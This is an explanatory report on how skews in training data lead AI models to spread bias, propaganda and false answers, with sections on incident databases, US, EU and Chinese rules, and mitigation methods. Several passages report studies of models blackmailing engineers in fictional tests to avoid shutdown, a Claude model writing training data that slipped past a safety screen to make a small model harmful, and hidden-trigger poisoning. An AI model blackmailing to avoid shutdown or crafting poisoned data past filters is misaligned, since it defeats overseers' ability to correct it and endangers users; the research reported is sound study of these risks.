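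Where an editor chooses to search can have a large effect on which incidents a database records. Between February and April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 entries, many of them older events that its editor had found through concentrated searches of Balkan news. Its roundup for May to July (AI Incident Database, 2026) contains a cluster from Kosovo, found after reports of manipulated media around an election prompted the editor to search local coverage. The editor warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company.

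The labels on incident entries also need checking. The OECD's entry on Google's health summaries classifies the harm as "realized and ongoing" and tags it with both injury and death. But the entry's description mentions only experts' warning that errors in the summaries could worsen patients' health, and it identifies no injured patient. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the way incidents enter a database to a funnel with a series of filters. For example, someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause and tell a journalist, and the story then has to reach the database. If a dramatic chatbot failure has a 90% chance of passing each of these four filters, about 66% of such failures will be recorded. If a quieter harm has a 50% chance at each filter, about 6% will be. Even if both kinds were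 equally common, the database would contain more than ten times as many of the dramatic failures.

Language and company size also affect which incidents are recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database includes only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the press, almost all from English-language reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The paper links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That ranking cannot show whose products are more likely to cause harm, because it doesn't account for how many people use them.

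Incident databases are especially poor at capturing social bias and political slant. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report. Small gaps in hiring like those Gao and colleagues measured also rarely produce one, because a rejected applicant has no other decisions to compare theirs with.

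## Why this is called a public-safety risk

Counts of incidents cannot show how much harm biased or false answers do, so people who call them a danger to the public rely on an argument with several steps:

1. Skews in training data reappear in what models write.
2. Many people rely on that writing to learn, look after their health, follow the news, vote or deal with an emergency.
3. It changes what they believe or do.
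4. Some of the resulting harm falls on people other than the user.
5. A few models serve most users, so many people get the same error at once.

Without the fourth step, skewed data would be a problem only for individual users. Because of the fifth, the harm might be too large or too sudden for hospitals, courts or election officials to handle.

### How well the evidence supports each step

Experiments that changed a model's training text provide direct evidence for the first step, that training data affects what a model writes, but many errors in released systems have other causes. So a critic can accept that chatbots endanger people and still deny that training data is the main reason.

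Surveys and company records show that AI is very widely used. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

Use for particular purposes varies a great deal:

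- **Health:** OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care, though this includes questions about insurance and bills.
- **Education:** in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classed about a tenth of messages as requests for tutoring or teaching.
- **News:** in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 7% of people across 48 markets used chatbots for news each week, rising to 15% of those under 25.

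These figures are probably too low for the end of 2026. They also measure use rather than reliance. For example, someone who asks an AI model about a rash and then sees a doctor has used the model but not relied on its answer.

Usage figures alone cannot show whether the risk is minor or very serious, because nobody has measured how often health answers contain dangerous errors from the training data, or how often readers act on them. Suppose 40 million people each ask one health question a day. If one answer in 10,000 contained such an error and one in 100 of the people who read it acted on it, 40 people a day would act on dangerous advice. If the rates were one in 1,000 and one in ten, 4,000 people a day would.

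Experiments show that slanted AI answers can change readers' opinions, and that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Similar research found that people who look things up with ordinary chatbots end up better informed. Wrong or slanted answers can therefore influence what readers believe, but this does not show that chatbots mislead their users on balance.

The claim that harm spreads beyond the user has the least direct evidence. Most of the documented injuries, such as the bromide poisoning, happened to the person using the model. Harm to others is easy to see when an employer or a court uses the model, but in public health and elections people mostly infer it from how diseases spread and how votes decide elections.

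### Why it matters that people share a model

The US standards institute (NIST) warns of "algorithmic monocultures" in its generative AI profile, a guide to managing the technology's risks. In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model and so fail together. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also describes widely reused models as possible "single points of failure".

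Sharing a model does not change the average number of errors, but it changes how they bunch together. If N people each have a probability p of getting a wrong answer, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

variance of the number of wrong answers = N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 10,000 people in a flooded town ask AI models whether the tap water is safe, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, 100 of them will be misinformed on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. Most floods would then produce few wrong answers or none, but an occasional one would produce many hundreds. A clinic that could treat 150 people would cope with independent errors, but not with a flood in which many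 hundreds were misinformed.

Real errors are more correlated on some subjects than on others. Public corpora have very similar political content, and all 20 assistants in Rozado's ranking leaned left. But the three models that Saravi and colleagues tested on dental X-rays hardly agreed on a diagnosis, and a single chatbot can answer the same question differently from one try to the next. One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who finds one can correct it for everybody.

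### Four routes from a bad answer to public harm

False medical answers can lead people to delay treatment or choose the wrong one. Someone who coughs during a heart attack instead of calling an ambulance mainly endangers themselves, but bad advice about infectious disease also endangers other people. If nobody were immune to measles, each case might infect 15 others, which is within the usual estimates. If 94% of people are immune, each case infects 15 × 0.06 = 0.9 others on average, and outbreaks die out. If false answers persuaded enough parents not to vaccinate their children that immunity fell to 92%, each case would infect 1.2 others on average, and outbreaks would grow. The victims would include babies too young for the vaccine.

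The training experiments show that a model can learn false claims about vaccines, but they did not measure anyone's decision to vaccinate. A model that repeats these claims could plausibly lower vaccination rates, and the effects could be severe, but there is no evidence that this has happened.

Services that use a biased model can treat people unequally, including people who may never have used a chatbot. A landlord, employer or hospital asks the model about them, and they see only the decision. When several services use the same model, a person wrongly rejected by one is also more likely to be rejected by the others. Suppose three landlords each wrongly reject 10% of good tenants. If their mistakes are independent, one good tenant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If they all use a model that makes the same mistakes every time, one in ten is rejected by all three.

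The tests of released models partly support this account. Dialect affected the models' judgments of people, but the racial gaps in hiring decisions were mostly small. Unfairly rejecting someone for a flat is a serious wrong, though most people would more readily call it discrimination than a safety problem. The word "safety" fits better when the unfair decision is about whom a hospital treats first.

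**Hostility towards groups.** NIST has a separate category for "dangerous, violent, or hateful content", and warns that denigrating or stereotyped text may contribute to violence. Grok's posts praising Hitler show that a popular chatbot can publish such text to a large audience, but not that any reader attacked someone because of it. xAI blamed a code update, not its training data. Of the four routes, this one has the weakest evidence that training data leads to physical harm.

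**Loss of shared facts in a crisis or an election.** In July 2026, a UN-appointed scientific panel warned that AI was weakening "the shared reality required for public trust", as quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust* (2026). If people cannot agree on whether a dam has burst or when polls close, officials will find it hard to organise an evacuation or persuade the losers that a vote was fair.

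A false claim about a new crisis seldom comes from training data, though an older falsehood in the corpus could make a rumour more believable. This route is also in tension with the argument about shared models, because people who all receive the same false answer still share an understanding of events. Their understanding will differ only if models answer different groups differently, which can happen when each group asks in its own vocabulary.

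### What international and American documents call the risk

Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into "malicious use", "malfunctions" and "systemic risks". False answers come under "reliability challenges", which are malfunctions. Deliberate persuasion comes under "influence and manipulation", a malicious use. Excessive trust in a model's output comes under "risks to human autonomy", a systemic risk. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from its training data could therefore fall under any or all of the three categories, depending on who caused the error and what users did with it.

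The report covered social bias in its 2025 edition but not in 2026, when its writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement other assessments, including the UN panel's, and did not conclude that bias had become harmless. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* includes "human rights, information & democracy" among its seven subjects.

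NIST's profile, which organisations may follow or ignore, has three categories that bear closely on training data:

- "Confabulation" means confidently stated false content. It covers both invented facts and falsehoods that the model learned from its corpus.
- "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" covers the amplification of existing biases, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform.
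- "Information Integrity" concerns content that does not separate fact from opinion or admit uncertainty, or that people could use in disinformation campaigns.

NIST published the profile in July 2024 under an order by President Biden. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the wider framework that the profile accompanies.

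In the same month, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended left-wing lean picked up from web text would not obviously break that rule, although a false answer caused by it could violate the truth-seeking principle.

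The order and NIST's profile can also conflict. NIST's example of bias is image generators that show too few women and members of racial minorities when asked for doctors or judges. The order's example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which the order attributes to training for diversity. A developer can satisfy both by correcting pictures of unnamed doctors without changing the race or sex of historical figures. But a federal buyer could still think a correction adds bias when NIST would say it removes bias.

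### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the number of people the models reach or because of foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

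Skewed training data easily fits most of this definition, since one biased model can end up in thousands of products. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. GPT-2 associated African American English with negative traits, and small models repeat false medical claims, so neither fault needs an advanced model. Nevertheless, the act's explanatory text lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among possible systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*.

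A code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, lists "discriminatory bias" and a tendency "to produce misinformation" as possible sources of risk. Developers must consider threats to non-discrimination and democratic processes when they draw up their own lists of risks. But the chapter names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and "harmful manipulation".

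The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. This definition fits a propaganda campaign better than a model that reproduces bias or misinformation from its training data without anyone intending it. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), which campaigns on democratic participation, welcomed the code's reference to democratic processes but called it too vague, particularly on elections.

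The code's reach is also limited. Signing it is voluntary, and in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters say they assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They asked the Commission to clarify that these duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission agreed, ordinary social bias would be even harder to classify as a systemic risk.

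Reporting duties depend more on the harm than on the type of model fault. The act counts an AI malfunction as a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Signatories must report serious harm to health within 15 days of knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved. A poisoning like the bromide case could qualify, as could unlawful discrimination in hiring, but a slight political lean would not unless it broke one of those laws.

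Under a separate duty, in force since August 2025, developers of every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open ones, must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks them to name the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected, with a shorter list for small companies. The summary covers both pre-training and post-training. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

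The Commission expects companies that build on a model to use these summaries to judge how diverse its data are and to guard against discrimination, but a summary could be only a rough guide. The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, an average of about 18,000 per site, so if a developer had collected them, many of the sites would probably be large enough to be listed. Readers still could not work out the network's share of the corpus, because developers do not have to disclose the exact mix. The list also would not show state-scripted articles that other sites had copied, or the pages that a chatbot fetches when someone asks a question.

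### What Chinese rules treat as unsafe data

China regulates the content of training data much more directly. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent discrimination, including when developers choose training data. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers check a sample from each source before collecting it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" information, they are not allowed to use that source. A national version of the standard took effect in November 2025.

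The standard lists 31 safety risks. Some, such as false information and discrimination by ethnicity, sex or age, would be familiar to European and American regulators. Listing others, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, protects the state from its critics. The standard also calls for developers who use foreign sources to combine them with Chinese ones, which is likely to add more of the state-influenced text that Waight and colleagues found to the training data.

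These governments therefore use the same words for different aims. In NIST's profile, bias mainly means harm to groups of people. In the American order, it mainly means a developer's political preference. European law covers fundamental rights and effects on society as a whole, and the Chinese rules add the security of the political system. If a chatbot says that China is an autocracy, an American agency could regard the answer as truthful, while a Chinese regulator could treat the web pages behind it as unsafe data. An agreement between the two governments to make training data "safe" would settle very little unless they also agreed on what "safe" means.

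### Whether "safety" is the right word

Critics object that "safety" used to mean protection from injury and now covers speech and politics. This matters because people accept urgent restrictions on a product that poisons its users, but expect open debate about inheritance tax rates. If a government calls a political slant a safety defect, it can treat one side's opinion as a fault for engineers to remove.

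Defenders of the wider meaning reply that false information can injure people just as a faulty product can, and that a society's ability to respond to a flood or hold an election is part of its safety. This argument is convincing for medical advice, emergency instructions and voting procedures, where answers can be checked and mistakes cause identifiable harm. It is less convincing for a general lean to the left or right, which may matter a great deal to democracy but has not been shown to put people in danger. The term "political bias" describes that lean accurately enough.

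A related objection is that fears about misinformation exceed its measured effects. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that generative AI would have modest effects because false stories were already plentiful and reader demand limits their spread. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low for most people and concentrated in a small group who seek it out. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

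This evidence applies only partly to chatbots. People on social networks see false stories mostly because of whom they follow, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a neutral question may get a false answer without looking for one. This difference makes the earlier research less reassuring, but it does not show that the harm is large.

Some who call this a public-safety risk argue that governments should not wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting can leave people exposed. The EU code adopts the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Uncertainty is a good reason to collect better evidence and to prefer measures that are easy to reverse, but it does not make the harm more likely.

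### Compared with what?

People who stop using chatbots will take their questions to search engines, social media or friends, all of which also spread errors, so the harm from chatbots depends on what they are compared with. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that calling something a harm assumes a baseline that it makes worse, and that people disagree about the right baseline when groups receive unequal treatment.

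The available comparisons with search engines favour chatbots or show little difference. In NPR's test, search engines failed to challenge false narratives about twice as often as chatbots did, and Luettgau and colleagues found that people learned roughly as much from one as from the other. Someone who cannot afford a doctor may get no advice without a chatbot.

A lower rate of false answers does not guarantee fewer false beliefs, because people may trust chatbots and search engines differently. Suppose 67 of 1,000 chatbot users receive a false answer and 150 of 1,000 search engine users see unchallenged falsehoods, as NPR's rates would imply. If 90% of those chatbot users believe what they read and only 40% of those searchers do, about 60 people in each group end up with a false belief. The 90% and 40% are invented, and researchers would have to measure the real percentages. The comparison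 is also becoming harder because search engines now put AI summaries above their links.

### Who decides what the data should say

Government control of training data could cause the problem it is supposed to prevent. Waight and colleagues' results suggest that state control of newspapers already affects models. Direct control over what developers may collect would give a government a more reliable way to influence models. The Sociable objects more broadly, accusing the UN's supporters of wanting the power over information that technology companies have now.

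Anyone who makes that accusation concedes that somebody already has this power. Every developer chooses sources, filters and example answers, so even without government involvement, a corpus reflects the choices of a few companies. Users can escape one company's choices by switching to another's chatbot, but a national rule binds every developer in the market, and breaking it may be a crime.

The objection also applies far more strongly to some rules than to others. A duty to publish a list of sources leaves developers free to use what they like and lets outsiders criticise the result. A ban on sources that offend core socialist values imposes a political slant by design. The American order falls in between, because it affects only what the government buys, but officials must still decide which answers are neutral, and developers who want federal contracts have a reason to guess what those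 officials would prefer.

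## What reduces the problem, and at what cost

Developers can try to correct a skew when they choose the training data, when they train the model, and when they decide what it can consult as it answers. Every correction requires someone to decide what counts as false or slanted, and most also lose something useful.

### Removing propaganda by source and topic

*TildeOpen LLM* describes an unusually explicit attempt to keep state propaganda out of training data. The model covers 34 European languages and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its developers first removed pages in every language from blacklisted websites, including outlets under EU sanctions, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator and the Pravda network. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups based on which words tend to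 occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

They give a legal reason for treating Russian differently. Most Russian web text comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison and the law also restricts what people publish about LGBT rights, so Russian pages on these subjects repeat the state's view more often than they would if people could write freely. Excluding a list of sites from the training data also misses copies of their text on other sites, and such copies made up most of the Chinese state-influenced text that Waight and colleagues found.

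Filtering by topic can catch those copies, but it deletes the state's critics too. Suppose the Russian text contains 900 pages that repeat the official account of the war and 100 that contradict it:

| Filter | Official account | Contradicts it | Official share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Site list that removes 600 official pages | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Topic filter that removes nine-tenths of both | 90 | 10 | 90% |

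The topic filter leaves the model with less Russian text about the war, but the remaining text is as one-sided as before. The filter might still help if the model relies on what it learned from Ukrainian, Polish or German pages. Nobody knows whether the model does this when someone asks in Russian.

The developers did not test the model for political bias or compare it with a version trained on unfiltered text. They explain that most bias tests exist only in English and that repeating the training would have cost too much. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also cite NewsGuard's test of the Pravda network's claims, but many of the errors in that test probably came from web search, and filtering the training data cannot fix those.

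The developers chose which topics to delete, although many of the banned sites were chosen by governments. They accept that this may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. The deleted groups of text could have included advice for gay Russians and essays by exiled opponents of the war.

### What filters remove by mistake

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The word list behind C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. The researchers conclude that filters affect women most.

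Their figures show the opposite effect for quality filters, which remove far more text. One filter, which kept pages resembling OpenWebText (a collection of pages linked from Reddit), removed about 33% of the mentions of women and 44% of the mentions of men. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the word list was applied and 24.7% after this quality filter. A developer who worries only about word lists could therefore overlook the filter that changes the corpus most.

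Quality filters may also remove minority slang from training data. *SLAyiNG* (2025) compares filter scores with how well a small Olmo model predicted each term in a new collection of queer slang. The model did worse on terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American English is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open corpora.

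A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. These figures do not measure how often the list would remove an ordinary sentence about either group, because the comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged.

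Two linguistics students read 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the researchers deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed. It also depends heavily on who judges the sentences. The students would have removed some advertisements for sex work because the ads objectify women, but kept others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

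Filters can also miss harmful text. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a screen similar to Anthropic's but still make a small model behave harmfully. The Claude model eventually succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

### Adding text and changing the mix

When a corpus contains too little text of some kind, a developer can repeat the text it has. The TildeOpen developers repeated text in smaller languages up to about 2.5 times, and gave the languages equal time at the start and end of training. Professional editors marked errors in samples of the model's writing. They found fewer than one error per 100 words of Latvian, compared with about three for EuroLLM, another European model, and nearly ten for Google's Gemma 2.

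Gemma 2 still did better on tests of knowledge, correctly answering 71.2% of questions from national school examinations to TildeOpen's 66.6%. The editors read only a few thousand words per model, and the models differ in much more than their mix of languages, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of repetition. Repeating text also adds no new viewpoints. If state outlets publish a tenth of the pages in a language, using every page twice leaves their share at a tenth.

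Another approach is to leave offensive text in the corpus and correct the model afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained copies of a model with a billion parameters on the same text from C4, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. They then applied several corrections and had a program score the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100:

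| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means changing some of the model's internal values as it writes, to push it away from a pattern that researchers have linked to toxic text. Adding 4chan text to the training data made the uncorrected model more toxic but every correction more effective. The researchers think that a model trained on more examples of abuse forms a more distinct internal concept of it, which a correction can target without disturbing much else. In support, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's internal values about one percentage point more accurately when the training data included 25% 4chan text. Steering worked best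 when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and larger amounts made the steered models more toxic again.

This is good evidence that, at least for small models, the cleanest corpus does not always produce the cleanest assistant. The team trained each version twice, on at most 26 billion tokens, so the best share for a large model could be very different. Without the correction, the released model would also be more abusive.

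The result may not carry over to misinformation. An insult is often recognisable from its wording, whereas the false advice to cough during a heart attack reads much like sound advice. Slocum and colleagues found that models absorbed most false claims even when every document began with a warning. Labelling has had mixed results for toxicity too. Li, Chen and colleagues found that two methods that label each training text by toxicity roughly halved the toxicity score on one set of prompts, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but barely changed it on another.

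Developers can also write the text they want a model to learn from. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic attributed this mainly to web text that portrays AI as evil, and suggested that the best remedy might be further training on invented stories in which an AI acts ethically. A developer could try the same with stories about social groups, but it would then be deciding what good conduct looks like, and could just as easily use the method to promote a political opinion.

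Adding clean examples to training data can make planted ones more harmful, as Clarke and colleagues found in their hidden-trigger experiments. Training on the planted examples alone left a model's rate of harmful answers at about 7%, the same as before training. When the researchers added clean, contrasting examples, the rate rose to 16% when the trigger instruction was present. A developer who checks each collection of text separately could miss a fault that appears only when the collections are combined.

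### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Post-training can change a model's answers directly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, look for slants that appear only when two answers are compared. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to do the same for Islam, it declined to attack the religion and criticised only particular laws and movements.

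Their test has 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, with 20 requests about each topic. A judging model scores "sentiment consistency" by comparing the tone and framing of the two answers, and "helpfulness consistency" by rating how helpful each answer is. A model that hedges on everything can do well on sentiment consistency but not on helpfulness consistency, while one that readily argues for whatever the user wants can do the reverse.

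The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 requests. Half asked it to praise or criticise something, and the reward depended on how helpful the answer was. The other half were neutral, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each neutral request, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a subtly left-wing answer and a subtly right-wing one. A judge then placed Qwen's answer on a scale between them, and the reward was:

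reward = points for balance × points for helpfulness

Each answer's score was its balance points multiplied by its helpfulness points. An answer earned 4 balance points if it was at the midpoint, 2 if it leaned slightly and 1 if it leaned fully. It earned 3 helpfulness points if it was helpful, 1 if it was evasive and 0 if it was unusable. A balanced, helpful answer therefore scored 12, a helpful answer with a slight lean 6, and a balanced but evasive one 4.

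| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with an instruction to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The improvement is large and does not depend on one judging model. Three others also gave the retrained Qwen the highest average, although its sentiment score fell to 45.2% with the strictest of them. On a separate public test of whether models help opposing sides equally, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%.

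The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, however, because the score averages the model's helpfulness to each side instead of comparing them. A model that fully helped the left and half-helped the right would score 75%, higher than the 50% for a model that half-helped both. Much of the rise from 51.6% to 95.1% therefore comes from the model becoming more willing to write one-sided text on request, which is a drawback if people use the text as propaganda.

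The researchers chose which topics to treat as counterparts, such as Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter, or empathy and logic. Gemini's two answers then determined the midpoint. If one answer were closer to the facts, the midpoint would be less accurate than that answer. The researchers say the method does not change consensus positions, but their tests measure tone, helpfulness and preferences, not factual accuracy. The topics are also mostly American, and each test is a single question rather than a conversation.

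### Whether post-training removes a slant or hides it

Training also changed Qwen's responses to some kinds of request that were not used in training. When the model had to choose between policies, its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. In forced choices about saving lives, the weight the original model gave to other racial groups differed from the weight it gave to white people by an average factor of about 38, and training reduced this to about 3. Such choices are a crude measure of values, but they would probably have changed little if the model had only learned to balance its tone.

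Other evidence suggests that post-training often fails to remove the underlying fault. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human ratings had improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans but not how it judged people who wrote in their dialect. Li, Chen and colleagues cite research in which preference training did not remove the part of a model that produces toxic text, but only bypassed it. They also cite work in which later training for harmless purposes undid much of a model's safety training. A convincing test of consistency training would be to train the corrected Qwen further on unrelated text and check whether the slant returned.

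Other kinds of consistency training carry a further risk. As the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) suggests, making a model more consistent can entrench bad behaviour. The paper starts with models that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. Phan and colleagues avoid part of the entrenchment problem by using an outside judge, but the model can then inherit the judge's slant.

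### Controlling the model when it answers

The easiest correction is to give the model a standing instruction to be even-handed, as Anthropic does for Claude on its own website. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's instruction to Claude Opus 4.7, sentiment consistency, a measure of balance, rose by 11.5 percentage points, but helpfulness fell by 11.9.

Many systems also use guardrails, separate programs that block text they classify as unsafe. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three of them on a sentence alleging that Democrats were using asylum to bring in foreigners as part of a voter drive. All three flagged it, but none of the four corpus filters did. One of the students would have kept the sentence to avoid losing a political viewpoint. The companies that build guardrails define the categories of unsafe text. Meta's categories follow its own usage policy, and Alibaba's include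 "politically sensitive" topics.

Another option is to have the chatbot answer from a list of vetted sources. An operator can update the list within hours, whereas changes to the training data take effect only when the developer retrains the model. In the experiment on disputed territories, giving models text from Wikipedia usually made their answers more accurate, but the experiment also used Wikipedia to judge accuracy.

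With retrieval, a model relies on the few pages that a search returns instead of billions of pages. A false page about coughing may then be the only page in the model's input, whereas the training data also includes the pages that correct it. Vetting sources lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, since even a highly rated news site carried the false story about the Chinese cargo plane. Many reputable newspapers also refuse AI crawlers unless the developer pays, which limits the vetted sources a model can use.

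Vetted sources will not cover every question. Suppose they cover 80 of every 100, and a chatbot gets 3% of those wrong. If it answers the other 20 from the open web and gets 30% of them wrong, users receive 8.4 false answers per 100 questions. If it declines to answer those 20, users receive 2.4 false answers, but the unanswered questions would probably include many about small towns, rare diseases and minority communities, because fewer vetted sites cover them.

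Users can check an answer against its citations, but the linked page does not always support it. Software can automatically check claims against a knowledge base, though Alber and colleagues' medical screen also flagged many harmless passages. Whoever builds the knowledge base decides what counts as true, and if it is based on older papers, outdated claims might pass the check, such as the claim that kidney test results should be adjusted for race.

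### What open data lets outsiders check

Publishing a corpus lets people outside the company find faults in it and apply their own standards, though it doesn't correct those faults. Researchers could measure what C4's blocklist removed only because they had the text from before and after filtering. With the Olmo models, anyone can search the training data for the advice about coughing, count the documents for and against it, and check whether an answer repeats a passage word for word.

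Another method compares gradients, which show how training on a text would change the model's adjustable numbers. If a training document and a later answer would change them in similar ways, the document may have contributed to the answer, even if the two share no wording. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests this on models that began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure computer code. Even a close match would not prove that the document contributed. A stronger test is to delete the documents, retrain the model and ask again, but outsiders can rarely afford to do this for a large model.

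Most developers do not publish enough information for any of these checks. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that they have recently become less open. They found no mention of filtering harmful text in the report on DeepSeek-V3, and only a general description in the one on Google's Gemma. The summaries that EU law now requires list the largest data sources, but not the exact mix.

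If developers publish their training data, propagandists could search it to learn which of their pages passed the filters. Developers also usually cannot republish journalism they have licensed, so a fully open corpus may have to leave out some of the most reliable news.
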